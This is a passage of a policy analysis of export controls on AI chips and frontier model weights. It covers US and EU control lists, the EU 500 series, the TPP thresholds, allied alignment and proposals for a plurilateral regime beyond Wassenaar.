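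Partners still face some burdens under the exception. Miller & Chevalier (2024) warn that the worldwide controls may require an American company that makes a listed item to notify CFIUS, the US investment-screening committee, before it accepts foreign investment, even if the investor comes from an eligible country.

This exception does not cover the H200s in the invented case. BIS controls AI chips separately, under 3A090, and a country cannot earn an exemption by adopting the same control. Malaysia's controls on AI chips may help the supplier get a licence, but the supplier must still apply for one.

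### The EU's 500 series

National lists cause a problem in the EU because goods move freely between member states. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, warned that a company could move an item from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. As a partial remedy under EU law, member states notify the Commission of their national lists, and any other member state may then choose to require licences for the same items (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026).

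The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) closes this gap with a common list. In force since 15 November 2025, it added entries that no international group had approved. These entries are called the 500 series because their third character is a 5, as in 3A501. They cover AI chips, quantum computers and related parts, and many chipmaking tools.

The Commission may amend the EU list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of international export-control groups. Akin Gump's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* reports that in January 2024 the Commission proposed using this power for items that most members of a group supported but some had blocked. On 23 May 2025, the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The European Commission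 (2025) reasons that such commitments count even if the Arrangement has not yet added the items to its list.

This reading is plausible because the law refers to what states have accepted, which may differ from what the Arrangement has published. But Cyprus belongs to the EU and not to the Arrangement, so it cannot have accepted anything as a member. A company challenging an entry could point this out, or argue that a promise among the 27 EU governments is not a commitment under the Arrangement, which has 42 members.

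The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have two months to object to an update, and either can extend this period by two more months. They can block it but not rewrite it. The Commission adopted the 2025 update on 8 September and published it on 14 November, after the objection period had passed, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

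The Commission's power to amend the list also has a time limit, originally five years from 9 September 2021. The Commission had to report on the power at least nine months before the term ended, but its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) is dated 24 July 2026, more than seven months late. In it, the Commission asks for a tacit extension of five years. It adopted its next update on 14 September 2026, a few days after the original term expired, so that update depends on the extension. A company could challenge the update in court because the report was late, but that seems a weak reason to annul an update that neither Parliament nor the Council blocked.

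The 2026 update took effect on 20 November. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), it follows further commitments that member states reported on 15 April. The update adds less powerful data-centre chips, more chipmaking equipment, and items from other industries, such as equipment for 3D-printing parts that contain explosives.

### AI chips are on the lists, but models are not

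The 2025 regulation controls chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more, which it calculates with the same formula as the United States. The H200 is well above this, at about 15,800. Since November 2026, the EU has also controlled chips with a TPP from 1,600 to just under 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92 and they are designed for data centres.

An example in the 2025 text wrongly states that a chip reaches the threshold of 6,000 at 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The correct figure is 375 trillion, since 300 × 16 is only 4,800. That is the American threshold, so the drafters may have adapted the American text and forgotten to change one figure. The example could mislead manufacturers, who should use the formula instead.

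The table applies both sets of rules to the H200 and four invented chips.

| Chip | US list | EU list before 20 November 2026 | EU list now |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TPP 5,000, density 6.5, for data centres | Yes | No | Yes |
| TPP 5,000, density 6.5, for gaming | Yes | No | No |
| TPP 5,000, density 5, for data centres | Yes | No | No |
| TPP 3,000, density 3, for data centres | Yes | No | No |

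The two lists also differ in when exports need a licence. A US listing for AI chips requires a licence for about 45 countries and for certain buyers elsewhere. An EU listing requires permission for every destination outside the EU, but a standing authorisation called EU001 covers eligible exports to nine close partners, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. Unlike the American exception, EU001 does not require the partner to control the same item. The EU list also covers used goods. If the Irish data centre in the invented case had H200s and wanted to sell them to Malaysia, it would need an Irish licence as well as an American one.

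None of these lists appears to name general-purpose AI models or their weights. Descriptions of the American rule mention only hardware and related software and technology, and BIS repealed its separate entry for weights in November 2026. *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, in The Brussels Times, lists chips and electronic assemblies among the EU's latest additions, but no models. The developer of a specialised model, such as one that designs chips, should still check the software and technology sections, because those can cover tools for making listed equipment.

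### The United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Norway

In March 2024 the United Kingdom listed quantum, chip and 3D printing technologies under three national codes, PL9013 to PL9015, according to Strong & Herd's *NTE 2025/30 Export Controls* (2025). On 16 December 2025 the UK replaced those codes with its own 500 series. The government said in its notice to exporters, *NTE 2025/30* (2025), that it wanted Great Britain's rules to match those in Northern Ireland, where EU controls apply directly.

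EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes the British and EU lists as broadly aligned, but details may differ, so exporters should check the British thresholds. The EU's November 2026 additions have made the lists differ again unless Great Britain has already copied them. A company in Belfast could then need a licence for a machine that its competitor in Bristol can export without one.

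Norway incorporates the EU list into its own regulations, and Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026) expects it to adopt the latest additions too. Japan's September 2024 controls covered semiconductors, quantum computing and scanning electron microscopes, while Canada's covered quantum computing and advanced semiconductors. These general descriptions don't show whether either country controls AI chips, or at what threshold.

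In April 2024, Japan's trade ministry also proposed cooperation with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, which are outside the Arrangement. Their cooperation could matter more for AI chips than adding another European country would, because the United States sees a high risk of diversion in two of them.

### How governments could list closed weights

If the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU decided in January 2027 to control the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, one government would have to draft the text and persuade the others, because no permanent secretariat writes plurilateral controls. The United States could start from its repealed entry, 4E091.

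The drafters would first need to agree on how to count training compute, especially for a small model trained on a large model's answers. The repealed American rule could include the operations used to train the large model, but the EU AI Act's guidelines exclude them. If each government kept its own method, the same threshold could cover the small model in the United States but not in Europe.

States that want to control model weights would also have to decide whether to class them as software or technology. The United States chose technology. The EU's November 2026 update offers a partial precedent for controlling data files, because it lists technical databases that help equipment detonate or jam improvised bombs. But it defines those databases by the equipment they serve, and a general-purpose model serves no particular equipment. An entry for model weights would therefore need another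 criterion, such as training compute.

As with a Wassenaar entry, published weights would stay exempt in the EU unless the drafters also changed the list's general notes.

Each government would then adopt the entry under its own law. Earlier controls give some idea of how long this takes.

| Step | Earlier example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| BIS adopts a worldwide licence requirement | Rule of 6 September 2024 | In force on publication, with a 60-day delay for some quantum items |
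| BIS recognises a partner's matching control | Japan, September 2024 | 9 days |
| The EU turns a commitment by its members into law | 23 May to 15 November 2025 | 176 days |
| The EU does so again | 15 April to 20 November 2026 | 219 days |
| The UK matches the EU's entries | 15 November to 16 December 2025 | 31 days |

If all 27 EU governments accepted the commitment on 15 January 2027 and the process moved at a similar pace, entry into force would fall between 10 July and 22 August. November is more likely, because the Commission has adopted its annual update in September for the past four years and then has to wait two months.

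Reaching agreement could take much longer. The member states accepted the first set of commitments 16 months after the Commission proposed this route, and many of those technologies had already been through technical discussions at Wassenaar. If model weights also took 22 months from proposal to law, the EU entry would apply from about November 2028. A Wassenaar entry can take up to three years, so the EU route might save only a modest amount of time, and its main advantage is that Russia could not block it.

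If BIS imposed controls before the EU did, the American developer would need a licence to send a copy of its weights to Ireland until the EU entry took effect and BIS added Ireland to its table. Ireland could shorten the wait by putting weights on its national list. Once BIS recognised the Irish control, the developer could send the copy without applying for a licence. Moving the copy from Ireland to Malaysia would require permission from both the US and Irish governments.

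### Where matching controls fail

Control lists can diverge after governments have aligned them. In November 2026, the EU stopped controlling some technology for quantum computers under one of its general entries, though it still controls the computers and the technology for several key components. If the United States kept a broader control, BIS would have to decide whether EU countries still had equivalent rules. Countries can also implement a Wassenaar entry differently, but members start from a single text and can change it only together.

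Differences between national rules are expensive for companies that trade in several countries. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU has pointed out that smaller firms struggle with conflicting rules. A large chipmaker can employ people to compare thresholds, but a start-up may give up a lawful sale because it cannot tell which list applies.

Governments may also not learn of each other's refusals. Wassenaar members report refused licences to one another, but only for items on the Arrangement's lists. Suppose Japan refuses a licence for an etching machine that Russia has kept off those lists, and the buyer then orders a similar machine from the Netherlands. Japan might tell Dutch officials about the refusal, but neither the American licence exception nor the EU's 500 series requires it to. EU members share refusals with one another, so the biggest gaps are between Europe, the United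 States and Asia.

Some governments have commercial reasons to resist new controls. CSIS reports that European allies worry that controls openly targeting China could damage their trade and investment there. They also do not want rules that mainly benefit American companies. A control-list entry for model weights would raise this second concern, since most leading developers of closed models are American. France might ask why its own developer, Mistral, should need a licence to sell a model to a Brazilian bank when a larger American competitor can serve the bank over the internet.

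The American exception is a weak incentive in such a case. It gives companies easier access to American items if their government adopts a control, but few companies need a copy of an American developer's weights, because they can use the model remotely. Threatening to withhold chips would be more persuasive but would also make the arrangement look less voluntary. CSIS expects that if partners do not adopt equivalent controls, the United States may go back to extending its own law to foreign-made products.

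China can supply much of what these controls would restrict. Its developers publish strong open-weight models, and China has no obligation to follow the group's list. China's own draft controls on weights might restrict some exports, but Chinese officials would decide which. A company that was denied an American model could therefore download a Chinese one or ask the Chinese government for a better one.

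CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight. If a data centre in one of those 150 countries already had a copy of a model's weights, adding another European country to the group would do little to restrict its use of them.

### "Wassenaar minus one" and a new regime

In January 2024, American and EU officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", which could mean expelling Russia from the Arrangement or continuing without it. Expelling Russia would need Russia's own vote, so the serious proposals are for a new group.

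CSIS doubts that governments would replace the Wassenaar Arrangement with a smaller group that excludes Russia. Many national laws refer to the Wassenaar lists, and abandoning the Arrangement could undermine those laws. A smaller group would also lack the Arrangement's broad membership, which includes India and Turkey. European governments might refuse to join a body that China regarded as hostile.

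The legal objection applies only if the new group replaces the Arrangement. Governments could keep the existing entries under the Arrangement and use a smaller group for new technologies. The German engineering association VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 companies, has made a similar request that Wassenaar members adopt the controls they have already discussed even if Russia vetoes them. Two Swedish industry associations would go further and give the EU its own regime.

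A year after CSIS published its criticism, the EU introduced the 500 series, which gives the critics part of what they want. It shows that governments can agree on detailed entries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement without damaging the old lists. But those governments all belong to the EU, which already had a common list and an institution to write it. The United States, Japan and South Korea share no such institution.

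A worldwide licence requirement may ease the diplomatic problem, because it also applies to allies and need not mention China. Chinese officials will still notice whose applications are refused. Listing an item commits a government to review exports but not to refuse them, so the EU's first updates are a limited test of European resolve.

CSIS reports that experts see the American licence exception as the most practical option, and that some would later add small groups similar to the G7, with members such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. Members of such a group could tell each other which export licences they had refused, and could decide faster than Wassenaar's 42 states. The group would work well for chipmaking equipment, because a few countries make most of the advanced machines, but it would be less effective for AI models as long as China remained outside.

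A new group might also require a change in EU law. The Commission's current method relies on commitments that countries accept as members of existing groups, and those commitments would no longer provide a basis if EU states left the Arrangement. The Dual-Use Regulation refers generally to international "export control arrangements", so the Commission could argue that a new group was one. If that argument failed, the EU would have to amend the regulation before it could follow the group's list.

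If a smaller group also decided by consensus, a government that wanted to protect its own developer could block a control-list entry for model weights, just as Russia can now. Governments might accept majority voting on technical definitions, but few would let others decide what their companies may export. The American exception suggests a compromise. The group could agree on a text and a deadline, leave each member free to refuse, and end easier trade in that item for any member that had not adopted the control by then.
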